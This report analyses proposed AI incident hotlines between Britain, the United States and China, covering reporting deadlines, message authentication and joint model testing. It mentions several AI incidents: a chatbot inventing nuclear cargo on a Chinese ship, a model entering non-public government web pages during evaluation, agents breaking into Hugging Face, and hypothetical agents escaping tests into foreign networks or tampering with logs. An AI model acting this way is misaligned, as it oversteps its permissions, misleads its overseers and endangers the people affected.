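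On 18 September, CNN reported that an AI mistake had nearly caused a confrontation between the United States and China. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, retells the story. That spring, during the American conflict with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US special operations command had used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless, and the military called off the operation. CNN based its story on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not familiar with the matter.

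Two days after CNN's story, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spent eight hours with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Leaving chips out may have helped, since much of what China said in Geneva was about the American restrictions.

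Huxiu's author, Wang Zhiyuan, infers from the dates that the cargo ship incident led to the proposal, though he notes that neither government has connected the two. The dates are weak evidence, because American officials presumably knew about the mistake months before CNN did, and because the presidents had already agreed to discuss AI in May. The incident may still have influenced them, but it is a better argument for keeping people in charge than for a hotline. If American officers had called Beijing about the cargo, they would have heard a denial whether or not the report was true. Catching the mistake took an experienced person with the time and authority to reject the chatbot's work.

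### The two texts of 26 September

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the Chinese account covered in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that their countries could continue the dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI should remain "always under human control". Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

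Each government then published its own list of results. The American list is a White House fact sheet, which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Xinhua published the Chinese list, in which AI is the seventh of eight items.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
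| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The promise of a channel is identical in the American and Chinese texts apart from one word. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese government did not use it in its own text. The difference is harmless if it is only one of vocabulary. But under the usual meaning of "superintelligence", a channel for "SI incidents" would have no use yet, and it would not cover a chatbot that invents a cargo of nuclear parts. The Americans probably do mean AI in general, because Bessent has spoken of incidents involving either country's existing models.

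The difference over timing is also small. An October meeting would have fitted the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange although they were only just establishing the dialogue, presumably because officials had already talked that summer.

Neither text defines an incident. In the New York talks, the Americans had described alerts about incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Wang reports that the two sides had not settled who would decide whether an incident met that standard, and that China wanted reciprocal terms so that Washington could not set them alone. This is one commentator's account, but the disagreement is easy to believe, because if each government judges for itself, it can stay silent about its own accidents and demand explanations for the other's.

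The standard would also determine how busy the channel was. Wang cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which had recorded 1,664 cases of AI acting outside human control by August, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. Most of the cases would have been trivial or of no interest to the other government, and officials who had to read them all might miss one that mattered.

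A case from Australia is harder to classify. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the site had been Chinese, an American official could reasonably have decided that seeing health statistics did not threaten any country's national security and made no call, but a Chinese official who discovered an American AI inside a government system would probably have disagreed.

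### Who runs the channel, and was it working?

Treasury Secretary Bessent, already the main American negotiator with He Lifeng on trade, took charge of the matter for the United States. Wang wrote in late September that nobody on the Chinese side had clearly taken responsibility for the hotline, which he thought was still only a concept.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the plans in more detail than either government's September text. He said the two countries had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the Chinese government's public summary did not mention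 testing or human judgment, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

However, Chinese state media had suggested a similar agenda. On 1 October, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) proposed that the two countries use the dialogue to improve risk assessment, keep systems controllable, prevent malicious use and deal with sudden dangers. A commentary does not commit the government, but state media would be unlikely to recommend subjects that Beijing had ruled out.

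EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. They had not announced a date for the dialogue either. A week later, the Chinese news organisation Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month, in a caption to an opinion article, Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. Neither government appears to have announced before Metreweli spoke that the channel was open, or named anyone who would answer it. Although officials may have set it up quietly, it is safer to treat the hotline as one that has been agreed but is not yet running.

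### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, with a fourth meeting due in Miami in December. Bessent boasted that no earlier American and Chinese leaders had met so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The AI agreements therefore date from a period of unusually good relations, and the two governments have not yet had to maintain them through a serious dispute.

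Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add any. But on the same day he still opposed global rules that he thought could hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump also mentioned that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports.

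According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Beijing had been using this phrase since October 2023, when it published principles for governing AI, so Xi conceded nothing by repeating it.

Bessent made the strongest claim about Shenzhen, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". If this is right, the presidents went much further than the nuclear statement of 2024, because most military decisions don't involve nuclear weapons. But according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement in several ways during the same interview. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major military operation should begin without human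 involvement.

"Any" decision is a much broader standard than "major" operations. A drone that picks out and attacks a single lorry has made a military decision, but hardly anyone would call the attack a major operation. "Involved" is vague, as is "control" in Metreweli's proposal.

Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Both governments had published the 2024 sentence about nuclear weapons, so either could quote it to the other. The only evidence for the 2026 agreement is the American minister Bessent's recollection of a conversation he was describing as a success. The Chinese might remember it differently, or might say that Xi had only repeated his general view about human control. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, other governments cannot rely on it.

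### Copied models and restricted chips

The two governments were competing over AI while they negotiated about its safety. The American accusation of 8 September concerned distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company can put millions of questions to an American model and train its own to give similar answers, which is much cheaper than developing the abilities from scratch. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the six companies and called the practice "industrial-scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

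Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it in talks in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regarded it as the main reason Chinese models were catching up. Two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

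The dispute didn't stop the talks, and China agreed to the channel less than three weeks after the accusation. Wang's explanation is that the hotline is for dealing with accidents, not for competing over AI. That seems right for a hotline, which is only needed to report something that has already gone wrong, but it is less convincing for testing. Outside testers have to ask a model many questions and study the answers, and distillation works the same way on a far larger scale. An American company that suspects Chinese laboratories of copying its models will not want Chinese testers questioning the next one before release. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

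Chips were the other source of friction. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The same day, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles around it, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

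Bessent insisted that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. But in the same interview he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were using. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why Beijing should report accidents with its models to someone who already calls them dangerous.

Some of Trump's advisers also want to keep the dialogue limited. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A line for exchanging warnings would easily meet that condition, but common rules on what companies must test before release might not.

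### Is China worried about AI itself?

China may have agreed to all this for reasons unrelated to safety. Talks on AI put China on an equal footing with America, and they give Beijing a regular chance to object to chip controls. But some evidence suggests that part of the Chinese leadership is worried about AI.

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI. It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway recursive self-improvement, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

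The essay's warning is close to Metreweli's, and it addressed a Chinese audience. Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn what they may say and should think about, so the essay would do little to impress foreign negotiators but could make it easier for a Chinese official to raise the subject at home. It does not set policy, however. China's leaders could believe that AI might escape control and still conclude, as some Americans have, that their own country should build the most powerful AI first.

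### How much of Metreweli's proposal was new?

Metreweli spoke ten weeks after Washington and Beijing published their agreement on a channel for AI incidents. Less than four weeks before her speech, Bessent had listed an alert channel, testing before release and human judgment as subjects for the dialogue with China. Her four points match that list so closely that she may well have had it in mind.

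Human control was the least original of the MI6 chief's proposals, since Beijing had been saying much the same for three years. A crisis line was not new either, at least between China and the United States. She went a little further on incident reporting, if she meant routine reports as well as urgent alerts, because the September texts mention only a channel. China had accepted at Bletchley that developers should carry out testing, and Bessent hoped to exchange testing methods, but Beijing had not publicly agreed to any such exchange with a foreign government.

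The MI6 chief's proposal mainly added Britain to what China had already agreed. The Bletchley Declaration was the most important AI agreement that both China and Britain had joined, and it created no way to pass on a warning. The channel agreed in September is only between China and the United States. If a Chinese model attacked a British hospital, China would have no duty under that agreement to tell Britain, which would have to hope that the United States heard about it and passed it on. A British line would fill that gap, and the American agreement makes it easier to ask for because China has already accepted the idea in principle. But Britain would be asking Chinese officials to staff another line before they had shown that the American one worked.

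## What would an AI hotline need in order to work?

Metreweli left nearly every practical detail open, but researchers have been designing AI hotlines since at least 2024. Most have in mind a line between Washington and Beijing, though much of their advice would also suit London and Beijing. They disagree about who should share the line, who should answer it and what should count as an incident.

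The fullest plan is Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. It proposes a small, voluntary channel that carries little besides technical facts. Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024) proposed a broader agreement that would also cover military systems and might include advance notice of large training runs.

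Chinese authors have published less detail. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, note that China has not yet set out a clear public agenda for its AI talks with the United States, which leaves Americans to propose much of it. However, in *China US launch AI dialogue*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University asks for reciprocity, with each side sharing incident reports and methods of testing models.

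### Two parties or several?

Elmgren and Koh would limit the line to the United States and China, because those two lead in frontier AI and every extra party brings its own agenda. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, takes the opposite view of nuclear hotlines in *The CATALINK Brief* (2026). It points out that a modern crisis would probably involve more than two nuclear-armed states, while the existing lines connect only pairs of them.

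CATALINK, the institute's design for a new leaders' hotline, allows both arrangements. Any two governments that have exchanged encryption keys can write to each other, and a sender can choose one recipient or several. Fully connecting ten countries would take 45 key exchanges, one for each pair.

Ruhl gives a hypothetical example that supports including more countries. An advanced AI at a laboratory in a third country starts behaving strangely, gathering money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China and the United States might have minutes to act together, but the people who could switch it off would be in the third country. Britain could be that country, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

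A separate British line would probably work best if it used the same definitions and message format as the American one, so that officials could forward a warning without rewriting it. The governments would need to agree beforehand on whether recipients may forward warnings. Without such an agreement, if Beijing told Washington about a fault in a Chinese model that British hospitals also used, American officials would have to choose between warning an ally and keeping a confidence.

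### Who answers at three in the morning?

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the line with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. The Chinese foreign ministry would run its end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's leading AI regulator. Each end would then have diplomats who know how to talk to the other government and specialists who know what has gone wrong. Sun Xiaobo, who directs the foreign ministry's arms control department, has already co-chaired an AI dialogue with Britain, so British officials would at least know whom to approach.

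Elmgren and Koh chose civilian agencies because political quarrels seem to disrupt military contacts most easily. Ruhl wanted the same line to cover military AI, or else an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. If an American drone lost contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, the American military would want to tell the Chinese military quickly that nobody had ordered the drone's next actions. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would instead adapt existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world.

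Separate lines for military and non-military incidents seem sensible, because the two kinds need different experts. But a caller often won't know at first whether an incident is military, so the two offices would need a way to transfer calls.

Either way, someone has to be on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours and a full-time official works about 37 of them, so keeping one person on duty takes at least five people. Keeping both a diplomat and an engineer on duty would take ten, before allowing for holidays. This would cost a government little, but it requires more than naming a contact.

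It is harder to ensure that the duty officers can act on a call. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that approval from the two leaders produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action. In the United States, Bessent's Treasury is leading the talks, although CAISI tests the models.

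### Permission to reply

Chinese officials have often needed approval from their superiors before they could take a call. An AI hotline would probably have the same delay unless both governments decided in advance what the duty officers could say.

Governments could safely let hotline officers acknowledge a message within minutes, pass its technical details to domestic companies, and promise a fuller answer by a stated time. A senior official should still have to approve any statement that the government had not ordered an attack, because an officer who guessed wrongly could make matters much worse.

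Elmgren and Koh think the Cyberspace Administration could send warnings to technical staff without first referring them to political leaders. That seems plausible for an incoming warning about someone else's model. But a Chinese regulator would very likely ask the leadership before telling a foreign government that a Chinese company's model had attacked it. British officials would very likely ask a minister first, too.

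### Which incidents justify a call?

American officials began with a broad standard that covered any AI incident that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent later said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks.

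Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude gradual problems and clearly hostile acts that investigators have traced to a state. The second exclusion would be hard to apply during a crisis, when nobody yet knows who is responsible. It would work better as a rule that callers may describe any attack but may not use the line to accuse anyone.

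*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tries to set rules precise enough to apply. It uses eight ordered criteria, starting with whether AI caused the event, to sort incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit an alert and those that other countries can ignore. Under these criteria, five of the ten cases examined needed coordination, two merited an alert and three needed neither.

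The five included sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users. These may well need international action, but they don't warrant an emergency call to Beijing. The criteria are more useful for a hotline where they set automatic triggers, which apply even if nobody has yet come to harm. Gomez and colleagues name three: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of its AI. A company can often observe these events before it knows whether anyone will get hurt.

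OpenAI's agents would have met the trigger for loss of control when they broke into Hugging Face. The American chatbot's false report of nuclear parts on a Chinese ship came much closer to causing a confrontation between American and Chinese forces, but it probably would not have led to a call, because Gomez and colleagues exclude military AI, as existing laws do.

There is also a case for sharing news before anything goes wrong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), like Ruhl, recommends that the United States and China tell each other in advance about training runs above an agreed size. That would give each side time to prepare, but it would also show how far ahead the other was. A hotline is more likely to survive if it doesn't depend on either government revealing its progress.

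### What the message should contain

A useful first message could be very short. The recipient needs to know what happened and when, which systems are affected, whether the AI is still running, and what to block or switch off. The sender should separate facts from guesses and say when the next message will come. OpenAI had to correct and extend its first account of the Hugging Face break-in. Such corrections look less suspicious if the sender has already said which parts were uncertain.

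An AI hotline would need to carry more detail than the incident reports companies file with regulators. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, requires reports to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Those details are enough for a regulator, but a hospital under attack also needs the network addresses the attack is coming from.

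Each government should probably write in its own language and let the recipient translate, as on the 1963 line. Some words will still have no exact equivalent. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a report of an AI *anquan* incident could describe an accident or an attack. A British official who read it as "security" might think Beijing was alleging hostile action. Godek and Elmgren put shared definitions first among the tasks of their proposed dialogue, and a bilingual list of a few dozen terms would be a good start. Machine translation could produce a quick draft, but a person who knows both languages and the subject should check it before anyone acts.

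### Knowing that the message is real

Anyone with a few recordings of a minister can now imitate their voice, and video is no longer good proof of identity either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* cites AI-generated audio and video as a reason to rethink crisis communications. The institute's device, the Puck, sends only text, and two governments must exchange encryption keys in person before using it.

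The sender's device uses a shared secret key to calculate a short code from the message, and attaches the code. The recipient's device repeats the calculation with the same key. If someone has changed even one word, the codes won't match, and an impostor without the key can't calculate the right code. Governments could also encrypt their messages with single-use random keys, as on the 1963 line. That method doesn't rely on any mathematical problem being hard, which is reassuring after the cryptography discoveries of late November.

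Neither government has to trust the other's equipment, because the institute publishes its design and each state would buy its own parts and build its own device. The software is simple so that users can know what every line does. An attacker who controlled an official's ordinary computer might still feed the official false information to send, and the device would authenticate the message. The device verifies only where a message came from, so people still have to judge whether it is true.

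The full CATALINK system includes a worldwide radio network meant to keep working during a nuclear war. An AI hotline probably doesn't need that, but it does need a second route in case an attack takes down the first.

### Evidence that gives little away

A denial alone is unlikely to change anyone's mind, so officials need a way to send evidence quickly. The most useful evidence for a victim is often the least secret: the times of the attack, the addresses it came from and the names of the files it left behind. The sender can withhold the attack code and the model's instructions.

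The sender may want to prove something later without showing it now. A computer can turn a log of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash, that changes if any entry changes. On the first day, London could send Beijing the hash of a British company's log and keep the log itself. A month later, inspectors whom both sides accepted could read the log and recalculate the hash to check whether anyone had altered the log since. A matching hash wouldn't show that the log was accurate on the first day, and AI agents may tamper with logs before anyone sees them.

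Logs can also contain other people's secrets. In the interview that Brown covers, Bessent said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. To report this to Beijing with full evidence, American officials would have had to read the Chinese data first.

Unrepaired software flaws are the most dangerous thing to share. A warning that identifies a flaw helps the victim, but the victim's intelligence service could use the flaw elsewhere. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days, and GCHQ has its own process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The safest course is to tell the software's maker how the flaw works and to tell the other government only which service to switch off.

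### Practising

Elmgren and Koh want routine exchanges to keep the channel ready for emergencies. The hourly tests of the 1963 line checked that the machines worked, but not that a message would reach the president. A good test of an AI hotline would therefore start when an engineer at a company reports an invented incident, and end when a minister in the other country has read about it. The two sides could run this test every few months and measure how long each step took.

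Routine tests would also make silence easier to interpret. If Chinese officials had answered sixty weekly tests within ten minutes and then ignored a real call, officials in London could rule out broken equipment and an unstaffed desk, although they still wouldn't know whether their counterparts were angry or undecided.

The hotline's operators should have a narrow brief that keeps disputes such as chip controls off the line. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a veteran American diplomat recalls that earlier talks with China turned into airings of grievances.

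### The company usually knows first

All this depends on someone telling the government about an incident. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that incident reports generally go only from companies to authorities, usually because a rule requires them. These reports should be a hotline official's main source of news about incidents at domestic companies. The American reporting deadlines also matter to Britain because most leading companies are American.

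These deadlines are much too long for a hotline. In a hypothetical case, AI agents at a Californian company escape a test and enter the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. At hour 0, an engineer in California finds out. The supplier has also just noticed an intruder, and part of a city is losing power.

| Hours after discovery | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Californian company learns what its agents have done |
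| 1 | Under Chinese rules on critical infrastructure, the supplier should have reported a serious cyber incident |
| 6 | Chinese leaders decide whether to retaliate |
| 24 | California's deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 72 | The deadline under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| 360 | California's deadline of 15 days for other critical safety incidents |

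Chinese leaders would have to decide 18 hours before the earliest American deadline. Even a report made under the 24-hour rule might not reach Washington. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the company to tell "an authority", which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, so a call to the local police might be enough. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, but it does not have to.

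The Californian company might not have to report. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The only trigger Gomez and colleagues found that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the law's threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A blackout that hurt nobody could fall below every threshold and still cause an international crisis.

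Other industries report incidents faster. American nuclear power plants must notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours of discovering an incident, depending on its severity, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). The paper proposes that AI companies also notify the government quickly so that it can coordinate containment. For a hotline to work, a company would need to send a few lines within about an hour, perhaps only "our agents may be in a foreign network and we are checking". Many such warnings would be false alarms, and companies will send them only if false alarms do them little harm.

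Shorter reporting deadlines still wouldn't help if the company hadn't noticed the problem. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in two days after it detected suspicious activity, sooner than the 72-hour or 15-day rule would require. But its agents had begun compromising Hugging Face's systems eight days before it noticed anything. The hotline office therefore needs to be able to question companies as well as receive their reports. If Beijing described an attack, an official in Washington or London should be able to reach an on-call engineer at every major laboratory that night and ask them to search their records.

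### Two treaties that require governments to notify

Elmgren and Koh would make the channel voluntary. In two other fields, Britain, China and other governments have accepted a duty to tell one another about accidents.

The first treaty followed the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later. The Soviet government first announced the accident publicly that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion, which would have met New York's 72-hour deadline.

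Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A country that has an accident must "forthwith" notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any state that the radiation may affect. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send further details such as the likely cause, the weather and radiation measurements. Every member must name a contact point. The duty doesn't cover nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers said they would voluntarily report accidents involving them.

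The convention has a loophole because it applies only when a release crosses a border and could matter for radiological safety in another state. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the area of the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. The Russian authorities denied that Mayak was responsible. The levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to harm health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone even if the ruthenium was its own. An AI agreement that covered only "serious" incidents would allow the same argument.

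The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations are more demanding. Governments strengthened them in 2005, after China had been slow to report the SARS epidemic. Governments must report even a single case of four diseases, including smallpox and SARS. Gomez and colleagues got the idea for their automatic triggers from this rule. For other outbreaks, officials answer four questions, such as whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad, and must notify the WHO if two answers are yes. The 24-hour deadline for notifying starts only when that assessment ends, so a slow assessment delays the notification.

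The WHO can also ask a government about reports it has found elsewhere, and the government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, on 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on a Wuhan health authority's website. The WHO asked Chinese officials about it the next day, and they sent details on 3 January. The response was slow, but the officials had not volunteered the news before the WHO asked, despite their duty to do so.

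Countries have sometimes suffered for reporting a danger honestly. When South African scientists announced the omicron variant in November 2021, Britain and many other countries restricted flights from the region within days. Similarly, if Chinese officials reported a dangerous fault in a Chinese model, Western governments could respond by banning it.

Outsiders discovered the Chernobyl fallout, the ruthenium and the Wuhan outbreak before the responsible government told them. AI has no equivalent of the Swedish radiation detector, and a victim may not know which country's model is responsible. So a British agreement with China should probably borrow the WHO's right to ask and the 24-hour limit for a first reply, even if reporting stays voluntary. A duty to answer questions would also be easier to accept politically, because it doesn't stop anyone from building a model. R Street's *AI Dialogue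 with China*, a sceptical commentary from an American think tank, supports crisis channels but opposes enforceable limits on American AI.

### What could Britain and China test together?

Metreweli also wanted agreement on testing and evaluation, which would have to happen before any crisis. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks the United States and China should start by discussing how to test models for the most extreme risks. According to its commentary, Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for such risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. British testers could therefore compare results with researchers in China.

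The most cautious form of cooperation would be to run the same test on the same public model. If British testers got an open-weight model to complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks and Chinese testers got it to complete only 35%, the Chinese team would learn that its methods underestimate the danger. In November 2024 the British, American and Singaporean testing institutes led a joint trial of this kind, without China, on a Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results.

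Even this would reveal how the team that got 60% gets more out of a model, which would also help a hacker. In biology the questions can be sensitive too, because a good test shows which steps in making a weapon are hard. Sharing them could also spoil the test, since a developer could train its model to give harmless answers to just those questions.

Each country could go further by running agreed tests on its own unreleased models and telling the other only whether a model had crossed a danger line. This would hide the details but still show roughly how advanced the best models were, and neither side could check the other's results. Checking would mean letting foreign testers use the models, which American companies already worried about distillation would resist.

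MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose that the two countries exchange only technical best practice and exclude access to American models and policy on open-source AI. That is realistic for Washington, but it would leave out Metreweli's greatest worry about Chinese laboratories, which is that they release models nobody can recall. Britain might do better to begin with these models. AISI can test a Chinese open-weight model after its release without anyone's permission, and could privately tell the developer what it found. If the developer found this useful, it might let AISI see the next model a few weeks before release.

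A hotline could build on some existing cooperation between American and Chinese researchers. Researchers in China have been the largest group of foreign collaborators for American researchers since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), though Americans do most AI safety research without foreign co-authors.

### Spying and lying over the line

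A hostile government could learn a good deal from a hotline. When Britain reports an attack, it reveals how quickly it noticed and which systems it cares about. An attacker who had broken into five networks and was asked about only two would know that the other three break-ins were still secret. China could also ask innocent-sounding questions to find out what British investigators knew.

Officials can limit this by deciding in advance what to leave out. They could round off times, describe a victim as "a hospital", and look for other break-ins before asking about one. Sometimes it would be better not to call. If British intelligence had already traced an attack to the Chinese state, Britain might learn little from calling Beijing and would risk warning the attackers.

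Deception is the more serious danger. During a real attack, Beijing could say that a company had lost control of its AI agents and ask for two days to investigate while the attack continued. It could also send a false warning to make Britain shut down a useful service. A government could tell the truth about fifty small incidents so that it would be believed when it told one large lie, so a good record on routine messages is only weak evidence of honesty in a major crisis.

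Governments could lie over a hotline, but they can already lie through embassies, and banning hotlines wouldn't stop them. The extra risk is mainly that ministers could act on a fast message before anyone has checked it. The remedy is to keep defending the networks whatever the message says. A British power company can block an intruder, disconnect damaged machines and restore its backups while diplomats wait for Beijing's explanation. Waiting delays Britain's decision on whether to retaliate, but it doesn't weaken the country's defences if the explanation turns out to be false. If the explanation is true, the delay might have prevented retaliation against a government that had not ordered the attack.

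## How was the proposal received, and could Britain carry it out?

Metreweli spoke on a Saturday. By Monday 7 December, neither Beijing nor Washington appears to have said publicly whether it wanted the hotline she proposed. Much of the reporting focused on other parts of her speech.

### What reporters picked out

The news agencies Reuters and the Associated Press (AP) both treated the speech mainly as a warning. Reuters' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (Holden, 2026) began with Russian operations in Europe and AI's acceleration of conflicts, then turned to Russia's casualties in Ukraine. AP led with catastrophic risks and cyber disruption. CBS News used AP's material but put the diplomacy in its headline, *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026).

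Fortune and The Next Web led on the hotlines instead. Lin opened with them, and Constantin paired them with testing before release.

Some outlets were more interested in her Arabic. Near the start of the speech, Metreweli had quoted the saying "Speak the truth, even if it is bitter" in Arabic and then in English. Cunningham (2026), in *Head of MI6 warns ‘front line has edged closer to home’*, put the Arabic in the headline for the American conservative outlet Human Events, noted that tradition attributes the saying to the Prophet Muhammad, and mentioned neither China nor the hotlines. CNN Indonesia's *Bos Intel Inggris MI6 Kutip Nabi Muhammad saat Pidato di Qatar* (2026) also led with the quotation, so the interest wasn't only partisan. The choice was unsurprising for a speaker in Qatar who had just said she spent her formative years in the Middle East.

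The Chinese news site Guancha reported the speech the same day under the headline *英军情六处掌门人：事关AI未来，中国有重要话语权* (2026), roughly "MI6 head: China has an important say in the future of AI". It listed her four points accurately but omitted her remark that China challenges British security. Its translation also made her sound more generous by turning the "valuable voice" she had credited to the Chinese government into an important *huayuquan*, a Chinese political term for the power to shape how others discuss a subject.

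The Chinese service of Sputnik, Russia's state news agency, reported in *英軍情六處處長：英國為遏制與人工智能相關的威脅希望與中國建立對話機制* (2026) that Britain "plans" to set up hotlines and a reporting system with China. Metreweli had said only that the two countries can agree on them.

### Who had answered by 7 December?

China's foreign ministry and its London embassy had apparently not commented on the MI6 chief's speech by 7 December, the first weekday after she gave it. Silence so soon afterwards means little, but it is perhaps mildly encouraging, because Chinese officials can respond quickly when British intelligence agencies anger them. By the morning after the head of MI5 gave his annual threat update on 13 October, the embassy had called his claims about Chinese espionage "completely fabricated and malicious slander", according to Global Times' *Chinese embassy rejects MI5 head‘s claims* (2026).

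The American government doesn't seem to have responded by 7 December either, and no leading AI company appears to have publicly accepted or refused her three requests.

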